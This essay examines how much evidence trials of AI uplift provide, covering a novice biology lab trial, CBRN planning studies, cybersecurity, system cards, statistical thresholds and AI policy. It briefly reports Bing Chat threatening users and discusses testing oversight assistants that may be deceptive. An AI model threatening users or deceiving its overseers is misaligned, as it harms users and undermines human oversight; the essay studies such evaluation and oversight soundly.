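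Suppose a model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous task from 5% to 20%. A trial with ten people per arm has only about a 2% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The other 98% would produce a reassuring null result, even though the model quadruples the success rate.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

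The trial randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. It assigned another 76 to a control group that had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. Only four people in the control group reported using AI tools, so there was probably little contamination.

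The preregistered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. The table combines it with the success rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production, with a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
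| Handling small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

Four people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five without them. No difference on an individual task was statistically significant in the main analysis. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and people with language models succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. The difference in success became significant (p = 0.025) when the researchers counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. This result is weaker evidence because the analysis departs from intention to treat and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

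The arm with language models also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because every step was measured on the same people, and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. An arm that happened to include a few more capable people could therefore lead on nearly all the steps.

After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that combined the five tasks. It uses results from all the tasks to estimate the effect on each one, which helps when few people succeed at any one of them. It estimated that language models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. For the three core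 tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. It was above one, even though fewer people with AI completed those tasks, because the model also used results from the easier tasks. A second model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further through the steps.

I think the assistant most likely gave a modest benefit. But the researchers chose the combined model after the primary outcome proved uninformative, and that model assumes that help with easy tasks is evidence of help with hard ones.

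### Which effects the trial excludes

On the primary outcome, the success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The same counts give an interval for the difference from roughly ten percentage points lower to seven higher. The researchers had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and the trial clearly excludes a gain that large for similar people in eight weeks.

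The result does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. With five successes in the control arm, at least 13 people with language models would have had to succeed, more than two and a half times the control rate, for the difference to be significant on the researchers' test. Yet a doubling could matter a great deal. If a thousand novices made the attempt, it would mean 132 successes instead of 66.

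An equivalence test would have required the researchers to say beforehand how much help is too little to matter. Mid-2025 models would have passed with a margin of ten percentage points but not with a margin of five. The choice depends on how many people might try and how much harm one success could do, neither of which the trial can measure.

### What people expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes forecasts that 77 people made before the results were known. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

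| Forecasters | Median forecast with language models | Median forecast with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| **Actual result** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The overall forecasts imply that AI would raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, multiplying it by 2.25. The trial excludes a 15-point gain but not a 2.25-fold increase.

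Forecasters still saw some risk after the null result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% for a scenario in which a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

Benchmarks had given good reason to expect more help. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in an account published by METR that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. He concludes that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from such scores.

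The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That falls between Righetti's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so he considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. Setting up and running the trial took a team of four more than a year. Four frontier models came out while it was under way. Participants received two of them partway through, one only four days before the end, so the result mostly reflects models that were already being replaced.

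### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The null result could mean that novices lacked laboratory skill that no chatbot can supply, or that the chatbots gave poor advice. If the advice was poor, the result will stop being reassuring as models improve.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND reanalyzed participants' conversations and notebooks. In the cloning task, they looked at a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with AI as getting this step right, and only 12 of them (21%) went on to complete the task. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, which puts the success rate of the hands-on stage as high as 41%.

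The 29 may have been more capable in other ways, so better advice might not have given everyone else a 41% chance. Still, the reanalysis makes lack of hands-on skill a less complete explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

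Participants may also have used the models poorly. Despite their training, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, though images could have helped the models diagnose problems. Participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more did not do detectably better at cell culture, but the interval was wide enough to include a large benefit.

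### Studies of plans and computer tasks

Most earlier trials graded written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a RAND study that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without language models from summer 2023. The study found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). Even if the teams had been split as evenly as possible into two arms, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

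OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4, published in early 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and neither gain was clearly distinguishable from chance. Each group had only 25 people per arm, which gave the trial 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger.

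Gupta and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, ran a much larger study with 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In each domain, one group planned with internet search alone, and another had an unreleased Amazon model from the start. A third group planned without the model, then revised the plan with it on a second day. Experts who did not know which plans involved AI gave each plan four to six ratings, which determined its scores.

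An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, equaled at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revisions. Only the improvement in the radiological domain qualified. Experts nevertheless judged some of the model's instruction to be of expert quality in every domain, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Amazon added safeguards for the radiological domain and reported that the model then stayed below the threshold in a repeat test.

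Such a strict rule suits a claim of benefit because it protects against false alarms, but it makes false reassurance about a dangerous ability more likely. A model that helps in both ways can still fall short in one of the two required comparisons, just as an effective drug can fail one of two pivotal trials. Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power further. For plans written from scratch, each domain had roughly 45 people with the model and 90 without it, enough to detect an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations at the usual threshold. If the researchers corrected for 30 comparisons, the effect would have to be about 0.73 standard deviations to be detected. The negative findings in the other three domains therefore do not rule out moderate help. The plans also could not be tested in reality, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would work.

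Help was much easier to detect on computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices up to 13 hours for the longest of eight sets of tasks. They report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

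The commentary *Novice Uplift?* reports accuracy of 5% without language models and 17% with them. The second rate is 3.4 times the first, so the published figure of 4.16 looks more like an odds ratio, which would be about 3.9 for these rounded rates. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so many of the answers come from the same few participants.

Several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were available in the laboratory trial. A large gain in answering questions evidently doesn't guarantee a comparable gain in carrying out a procedure.

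### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity the end result is easier to test, because researchers can let people attack a computer network built for the purpose. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a study of 40 people with varying experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). The researchers paired people by experience and randomly gave one of each pair an AI coding agent. Two security experts scored the severity of what participants found. When the researchers ran the same agent alone, with the same testing budget, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. Testing the agent alone could therefore understate what a skilled person might do with it.

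Other evidence is more limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one main participant, who learned to use an AI security tool over almost a year, and compared the results with those of 29 contestants from the previous year's competition. Such a study can show how a novice learns, but it can't separate the tool's effect from the participant's talent.

### What system cards disclose

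Developers also report trials in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes the trial for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using basic internet resources either alone or with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed no trials for the six other developers it examined, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

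A trial with nine people per arm has 80% power to detect an effect only if it is about 1.4 standard deviations or larger, so a null result would have been very weak evidence of safety. Anthropic did not require proof of danger before acting. According to its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

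Later trials used more skilled participants. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes trials with PhD-level biologists who had no weapons expertise. In one trial, participants had to plan a catastrophic attack, and expert graders considered none of the plans both greatly improved by the model and realistic to carry out.

In a separate virology trial, graders counted the critical failures in each participant's protocol. *Section 2*, from the same notes, gives averages of 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have been less helpful than Opus 4.5, so its higher average may reflect chance or differences between the participants. If so, some of Mythos Preview's apparent improvement could have the same causes.

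When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it considered the model capable of helping with known weapons but not across its threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5's successor, urges Anthropic to run more evaluations with people. Much of the testing elsewhere still involves only the model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes biology tests in which the model has to predict the results of experiments, invent computational methods and run a simulated laboratory.

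As Paskov and colleagues note, published results may leave out important methods for safety reasons, so outsiders often can't judge these trials.

### Novices, experts and other routes to harm

Some biosecurity researchers think that trials with novices study the wrong group. People with some training know what to ask and can recognize bad advice, so they may benefit from a model well before beginners do. Some past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. If this view is right, waiting until a trial shows that novices succeed would mean adding safeguards too late.

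The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose there are 1,500 novices for every trained biologist, and both groups are equally likely to want to cause mass harm. Experts would then pose the greater total risk only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed. This argument is weaker if a novice's chance of success is close to zero, and it can't be used to tell which group a new model helps first.

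Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are scarce and differ greatly from one another, and because success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Having each expert work both with and without AI would help, but would require matched tasks that are difficult enough to matter.

The laboratory trial also tested only one route to harm. Participants worked in a stocked laboratory, so they didn't have to obtain materials, and they never joined the separate tasks into a complete project. They could not ask other people for help online or use models specially retrained for biology. Some of these conditions made their work easier than a real attempt and others made it harder, so the success rates don't estimate how often an attack would succeed. Righetti still thinks the result is informative about other threats, because models' scores in different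 fields tend to rise together. That is a reasonable argument for expecting a model that becomes more useful in one field to become more useful in others, but a much weaker one for assuming that a null result in one field will hold in the rest.

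## How much evidence a decision should require

A company choosing an assistant for its support desk could buy one that doesn't help or turn down one that does. How sure it should be before buying depends on how much each mistake would cost.

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant helps, $G$ the net gain from buying it if it does, and $L$ the net loss from buying it if it doesn't. If the company buys nothing, it gains and loses nothing. Buying is better on average when

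$$pG-(1-p)L>0\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

Suppose a good assistant would save the company $100,000 over a year, and a bad one would cost it $400,000 in licences and lost customers. Then $G=1$ and $L=4$ in units of $100,000, and the company should buy only if it is more than 80% sure that the assistant helps. If a bad assistant would cost only $25,000, being more than 20% sure would be enough.

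This rule treats an assistant as either helpful or not. If the size of the effect matters, the company can average the gain or loss over all the effects that the evidence allows, and buy if the average is positive. A null result can then justify a purchase. In the earlier trial, the average saving was 0.8 minutes per ticket and the interval included zero, but buying licences that cost the equivalent of half a minute per ticket would still be reasonable.

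### The probability that a significant finding is true

A significant result at the 5% level does not make it 95% likely that the assistant helps. That probability also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. If $\pi$ is the probability before the trial that the assistant helps, and $\alpha$ is the chance that a useless assistant gets a significant result in its favour, then

$$P(\text{helps}\mid\text{significant})=\frac{\pi\times\text{power}}{\pi\times\text{power}+(1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

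If 100 of 1,000 assistants help, trials with 35% power will find a benefit for 35 of them. At a 5% false-positive rate, trials will also find a benefit for 45 of the 900 that don't help. Only 35 of the 80 positive results, or 44%, will be correct.

| Power | False-positive rate | Probability that the assistant helps |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 44% |
| 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 95% |

Only the last of these is enough for a company that needs to be 80% sure. The table slightly understates the evidence from ordinary trials, because a two-sided test at the 5% level favours a useless assistant only 2.5% of the time. Using that rate would raise the middle figure to 78%. But a team that checks its data five times and stops at the first significant result has a false-positive rate of about 7% in the assistant's favour, which lowers the figure to 56%.

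The starting probability makes a large difference. If half of the assistants help, a positive result is 88% likely to be right even in the trial with 35% power. An estimate near 10% comes from an analysis of 73 psychology studies, but Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, consider that too little evidence. They also point out that a starting probability means little unless it is clear which set of hypotheses it describes. The tenth version of an assistant that has helped similar staff nine times is much more likely to help than a new kind of tool.

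Medical regulators face the same problem when they let companies use earlier evidence in the analysis of a trial. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the FDA's description of a prior as information from before the study rather than as a subjective belief. A vendor could follow this by naming the earlier trials behind its starting probability and showing how the conclusion changes under a sceptic's lower one.

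### Whether 0.005 should be the standard

Kelly and colleagues want a threshold of 0.005 for new claims, but allow a looser one for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also want researchers to replace "significant" and "non-significant" with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong".

Lakens and colleagues were responding to an earlier proposal to adopt a threshold of 0.005 in many fields. Its supporters cited a project that repeated psychology studies, in which 23 of 47 findings with p below 0.005 replicated, compared with 11 of 45 findings with p between 0.005 and 0.05. Lakens and colleagues replied that researchers who adjust their analysis until p drops below 0.05 may account for part of this gap, and that about half of the findings with p below 0.005 also failed to replicate.

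They also worry that recruiting 70% more participants to meet the stricter threshold could use up money for replications, and that researchers might turn to students and online volunteers because they are easy to recruit in large numbers. The second worry is serious for trials of assistants, because a trial with 340 online volunteers may give a smaller p-value than one with 200 nurses and still provide much less evidence about nurses.

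Lakens and colleagues want researchers to justify their own threshold before collecting data rather than use a fixed one, ideally by weighing how bad a false positive would be against how bad a false negative would be. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, did this for drug trials. They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the US to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects and from rejecting a good one. They then looked for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

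The usual threshold for approving drugs gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of approval. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the best chance for pancreatic cancer drugs is 27.9%, because patients with no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails. It is 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver but only 1.2% for prostate cancer (analysis later published as Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019). A trial should also be larger when its result will affect more patients, which is a reason not to judge a chatbot with millions of users by a trial of 50 people.

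The same reasoning works for assistants. Suppose an assistant either does nothing or has the effect that a trial can detect with 80% power at the usual 5% level. The best rule is to adopt it if the trial's estimate, in standard errors, exceeds

$$\frac{\theta}{2}+\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)L}{\pi G}$$

where $\theta$ is the true effect of a helpful assistant in standard errors, here 2.8. The table gives the resulting chance of adopting a useless assistant.

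| Loss compared with gain | Half of such assistants help | One in ten helps |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 18% | 4.6% |
| Equal | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| 4 times as large | 2.9% | 0.37% |
| 100 times as large | 0.12% | 0.006% |

The conventional 2.5% threshold is about right when the claim is fairly plausible and the loss is four times the gain. Kelly and colleagues' threshold, which gives a useless assistant a 0.25% chance of success, is close to the best choice if the loss is the same but only one assistant in ten helps. The rule in the bottom row is so strict that a trial of this size would usually miss a helpful assistant, so it would be sensible to run a larger trial.

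A vendor that chooses its own threshold has an incentive to make it lenient. A fixed default prevents this, and it makes sense for published claims because researchers can't know how serious an error would be for each reader. If they also report the estimate, its confidence interval and the exact p-value, a hospital and a marketing department can apply different thresholds to the same trial.

### How much of a study outsiders can check

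A small p-value is evidence only against chance as the explanation for a result. Most of Kelly and colleagues' 33 guidelines deal with other matters, such as who took part, whether the two groups had equally good software apart from the AI, and what harm the assistant did. Researchers should check both groups for lost skills and excessive reliance, and disclose whether the assistant's maker paid for the study or supplied free access.

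The guidelines also tie the strength of a claim to how thoroughly outsiders have checked it. The first of four levels requires researchers to disclose what they did, including whether they preregistered the study. The second requires them to share the data, code and materials. The third requires an independent party to confirm that the code runs and that the registration is complete and predates the data. The fourth requires other teams to rerun the analysis, try reasonable alternatives to it and repeat the study with new participants.

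The first two levels are probably enough for a claim that an assistant saves a few minutes a day. A developer that cites a trial as a reason to release a powerful model should reach at least the third level. If the methods are too dangerous to publish, the independent party can work under a confidentiality agreement.

Kelly and colleagues admit that following all their recommendations is expensive for small teams, and that nobody has tested whether doing so produces better research. A small team could reasonably prioritize the primary outcome, a fair control group and an adequate sample.

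### When another study is worth its cost

A further study is useful only if its result could change the decision. After a first trial, the company that stands to gain $100,000 or lose $400,000 might be 64% sure that the assistant helps. Buying now would then lose $80,000 on average, so the company should not buy.

It could run a second trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and buy only if that trial succeeds. There is a 51.2% chance that it then buys a good assistant and a 1.8% chance that it buys a bad one. The average result is

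$$0.512\times\$100{,}000-0.018\times\$400{,}000=\$44{,}000$$

so the trial is worth up to $44,000. This assumes that the answer arrives immediately. If a new model will replace the assistant after a year and the trial takes three months, only nine months of benefit remain and the trial is worth $33,000. A nine-month trial is worth $11,000.

Delay matters more when the company is already confident. If it is 90% sure, buying now gains $50,000 on average. Waiting for a three-month trial gains $52,500, so a trial that costs more than $2,500 isn't worth it. Waiting for a six-month trial gains only $35,000. If the company is 99% sure, even a failed trial would leave it 95% sure, so it would buy either way and should not pay anything for the trial.

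These sums include only the benefit to one company. If 1,000 similar companies face the same choice, a three-month trial that none of them could justify paying for alone might be worth $33 million to them together. This is a good reason for governments or groups of companies to fund trials. Paskov and colleagues likewise see a role for public and philanthropic money in evaluations that no single organization has a reason to pay for.

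For questions that change faster than any trial can answer them, Paskov and colleagues suggest combining trial results with forecasts and scenarios. Forecasts can supply the starting probability in the calculations above, but experts' forecasts for both METR's coding trial and the biology trial were far too optimistic about AI.

### Waiting for evidence before regulating

The same arithmetic helps with a dispute about AI policy. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that the risks behind policies that commit governments heavily "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answered in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence.

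Supporters of a high standard of evidence have good reasons. A rule based on a mistaken fear can keep useful tools from people for years, and the fear that models would soon make novices far more capable in a laboratory looked less well founded after the biology trial. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can lead to unnecessary burdens as well as false confidence.

Casper and colleagues worry mainly that the available evidence is biased, because companies decide what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used demands for more research to delay regulation long after there were good grounds for it.

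*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to US agencies, describes a related danger called information capture, in which regulated companies can gain control over a decision by supplying large amounts of technical material that officials can't easily check. Since developers run many of the trials of their own models, a regulator that waits for conclusive trials may be waiting for evidence that only those developers can produce.

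A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are weak evidence of safety, because at the usual 95% confidence level they rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

The two sides disagree less when the type of rule is specified. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as duties to assess risks or report incidents. They list 15 such measures, most of which require documentation.

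The formula for $p$ supports this distinction. If publishing safety trials costs 1 unit and would bring a net benefit of 20 units when the risk is real, a government should require it if the chance that the risk is real is above about 5%. A ban that would do as much harm if mistaken as good if justified needs a chance above 50%. Advocates of evidence-based policy have themselves since called for testing before release, more disclosure, and legal protection for outside researchers, which are mostly process measures.

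Casper and colleagues are probably too quick to treat the burden of process rules as negligible. Filling out a form takes an afternoon, but running a trial like the biology one before each release would cost $1.9 million and take more than a year's work each time. Requiring such a trial needs its own justification, even though the requirement doesn't prohibit anything.

### What laws and company policies require

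As of late 2026, trials with people are mostly optional. As Paskov and colleagues describe them, the laws in the EU, California and New York concern evaluations in general, so a developer can use benchmarks and attempts to make the model misbehave instead of a controlled trial.

Developers' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a voluntary framework. The version in force since July 2026 provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports, with a procedure for external review. An outside reviewer could ask whether a reassuring trial was large enough to rule out a harmful effect, a question the company may not be eager to raise.

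The thresholds often concern how a model could help people, even when the tests involve only the model. In March 2025, Anthropic added a weapons threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Researchers can't randomly assign AI to state weapons programs, so evidence about this threshold has to come from substitutes, such as trials with scientists and tests of the model alone.

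Kelly and colleagues also point out that many thresholds refer to an increase in human abilities without saying whether the people in the comparison already have AI. If they do, each new model may add only a little to what people could do with the last one, and a company could stay below its threshold indefinitely (the "boiling frog" problem). The thresholds should therefore name a fixed comparison, such as people with internet access but no AI.

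### Decisions that can be reversed

If the company can cancel the licences, it can start with a few teams and use them as the trial, instead of either buying for everyone or waiting. Suppose it is 64% sure and gives the assistant to a randomly chosen tenth of its teams for three months. Its expected loss over those months is $2,000, compared with $80,000 for a year with every team. If those teams are enough for a trial with 80% power, the company also gets the trial's $33,000 value.

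A gradual rollout also reduces the cost of delay for a company that is 90% sure. If half the teams get the assistant during the three-month trial, the average gain is $58,750, compared with $50,000 if the company buys it for everyone at once and $52,500 if everyone waits. As in any such rollout, the order of the teams has to be random.

The company should decide beforehand what would make it stop the rollout. If 5% of customers normally write in again about the same problem, it could withdraw the assistant once more than 64 of the first 1,000 tickets lead to a repeat request. If the tickets are independent, this rule will stop the rollout by mistake about 2% of the time when the assistant doesn't change the rate, and will stop it about 96% of the time when the true rate has risen to 8%. It makes sense to stop for harm on weaker evidence than the company would need to declare success, since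 it can try again after fixing the problem.

Monitoring is much less useful for rare harms, which a small rollout can miss as easily as a drug trial can. It also doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe or if nobody would notice the failure.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later, but it can't undo publishing the model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy. The evidence for publishing them therefore has to be good enough for the whole life of the model, including the better uses people find for it later.

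For models that companies can still restrict, one of the researchers behind the biology trial has proposed running large trials about every six months and quicker tests for every release. Each trial would include several models, which is cheaper than running separate trials because most of the cost is in the setup. Researchers would also give those models the quick tests, to learn which scores correlate with real help to people.

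Suppose models that score 60, 70 and 80 on a quick test raise novices' success rate by 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. A new model that scores 75 would probably raise it by about 4 points, and a developer could act on that estimate until the next trial. If the new model scores 95, nobody has checked whether the pattern holds at that level, so the developer should add safeguards or arrange an earlier trial. A pattern based on three models could easily be a coincidence, so the first few estimates would need wide margins of error.

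This arrangement leaves some extra risk between trials, which is acceptable only if misuse is unlikely and the harm from a few months of it is tolerable. Developers also need to build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because good ones take months.

### Minimum evidence for four decisions

The ratios below are rough judgements, and anyone who disagrees with one can calculate a different threshold.

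| Decision | Loss compared with gain | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a writing aid for office staff | Half as large | 33% that it helps |
| Offer a clinical adviser to patients | 10 times | 91% that it helps |
| Rely on an assistant to supervise AI | 50 times | 98% that it helps |
| Release a model without special safeguards against weapons misuse | 1,000 times | 99.9% that it gives no dangerous help |

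A company can buy a writing aid without a trial of its own if it can cancel easily. It would be enough to roll the tool out in random order over two or three months and measure one main outcome, such as the time until a manager approves a document, including corrections. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would take about 98 people per arm if the company randomizes individuals, and more if it randomizes whole teams. A vendor that advertises a 20% speedup should meet the higher standard of a preregistered trial with typical users, because thousands of buyers may rely on the claim.

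The main objection is that a low standard for every minor tool could allow harm that nobody measures in any of the rollouts. If staff use AI for all their writing, they may slowly get worse at writing and at noticing mistakes, as the Turkish students got worse at unaided mathematics. A company could check this with little effort by having a random sample of staff write something without AI every few months.

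An AI that gives clinical advice needs a randomized trial that enrolls its intended users and compares using the AI with what they do now. The primary outcome should be whether users take the right action, and the trial should set a limit in advance on how many more emergencies they may miss with the AI. After the trial, the AI should be introduced gradually, with independent monitoring for harms too rare for the trial to detect. A trial with doctors can't show that the AI helps the public. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, members of the public did no better with chatbots than without them.

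Gathering this evidence could take so long that it does more harm than good. A trial needs thousands of people per arm to detect a change in rare but dangerous mistakes, and in the meantime patients would keep using general chatbots that have passed no trial. Withholding a fairly good adviser may do great harm to someone who can't see a doctor at all, as withholding treatment does to the cancer patients in Montazerhodjat and Lo's analysis. The answer is to lower the required probability where the alternative is worse, and to let updated versions qualify through smaller trials against a fixed reference version. The limit on missed emergencies should stay, because an adviser that wrongly reassures people can be worse than none.

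For an assistant that people rely on to supervise AI, the minimum evidence should be the confirmatory trial described earlier and a replication by a separate team using different faults. Judges should catch clearly more faults with an honest assistant than with ordinary tools. When the assistant is deceptive, they should still catch at least as many as with ordinary tools, within a small margin. After adoption, the developer should keep planting known faults in the judges' daily work. If judges catch 59 randomly chosen faults in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of faults of that kind.

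As in sandwiching, researchers can score only the faults that experts already know about, and adding more judges or planted faults can't change that. The trial result should therefore count only for models similar to the ones tested, and a much stronger model should require a new trial. Some developers would object that the alternative, unaided checking, may be even worse. That is a reason to use the assistant as an extra check before the trial is finished, but not to remove other safeguards because of it.

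A developer who claims that a model gives no dangerous help should first state a margin, the largest increase in success they would accept. If 5% of novices succeed without the model and the model makes no difference, a trial needs about 300 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of five percentage points. That would cost about $7.4 million at the biology trial's cost per participant, which is probably an overestimate because much of the cost is fixed. Ruling out an increase of two points takes almost 1,900 people per arm.

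Even then, one trial falls short of 99.9%. If a model is equally likely beforehand to give no help or to give help equal to the margin, it is about 97% likely to be harmless once it passes such a trial, and that figure applies only to that task and those participants. A developer should therefore release a model without special safeguards only after several trials that cover different routes to harm and include people with some training, along with tests of the model alone.

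Trials can help developers decide how strict safeguards should be and who may have access without them. They are useful for this even if, as critics can reasonably argue, no developer will ever meet this standard and every capable model will get safeguards anyway. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists and doctors, and trial results could help developers target them better. If a trial finds that a model helps trained biologists but not novices, for example, a developer could concentrate its safeguards on the questions that only trained people would know to ask, and leave basic laboratory advice open to everyone.
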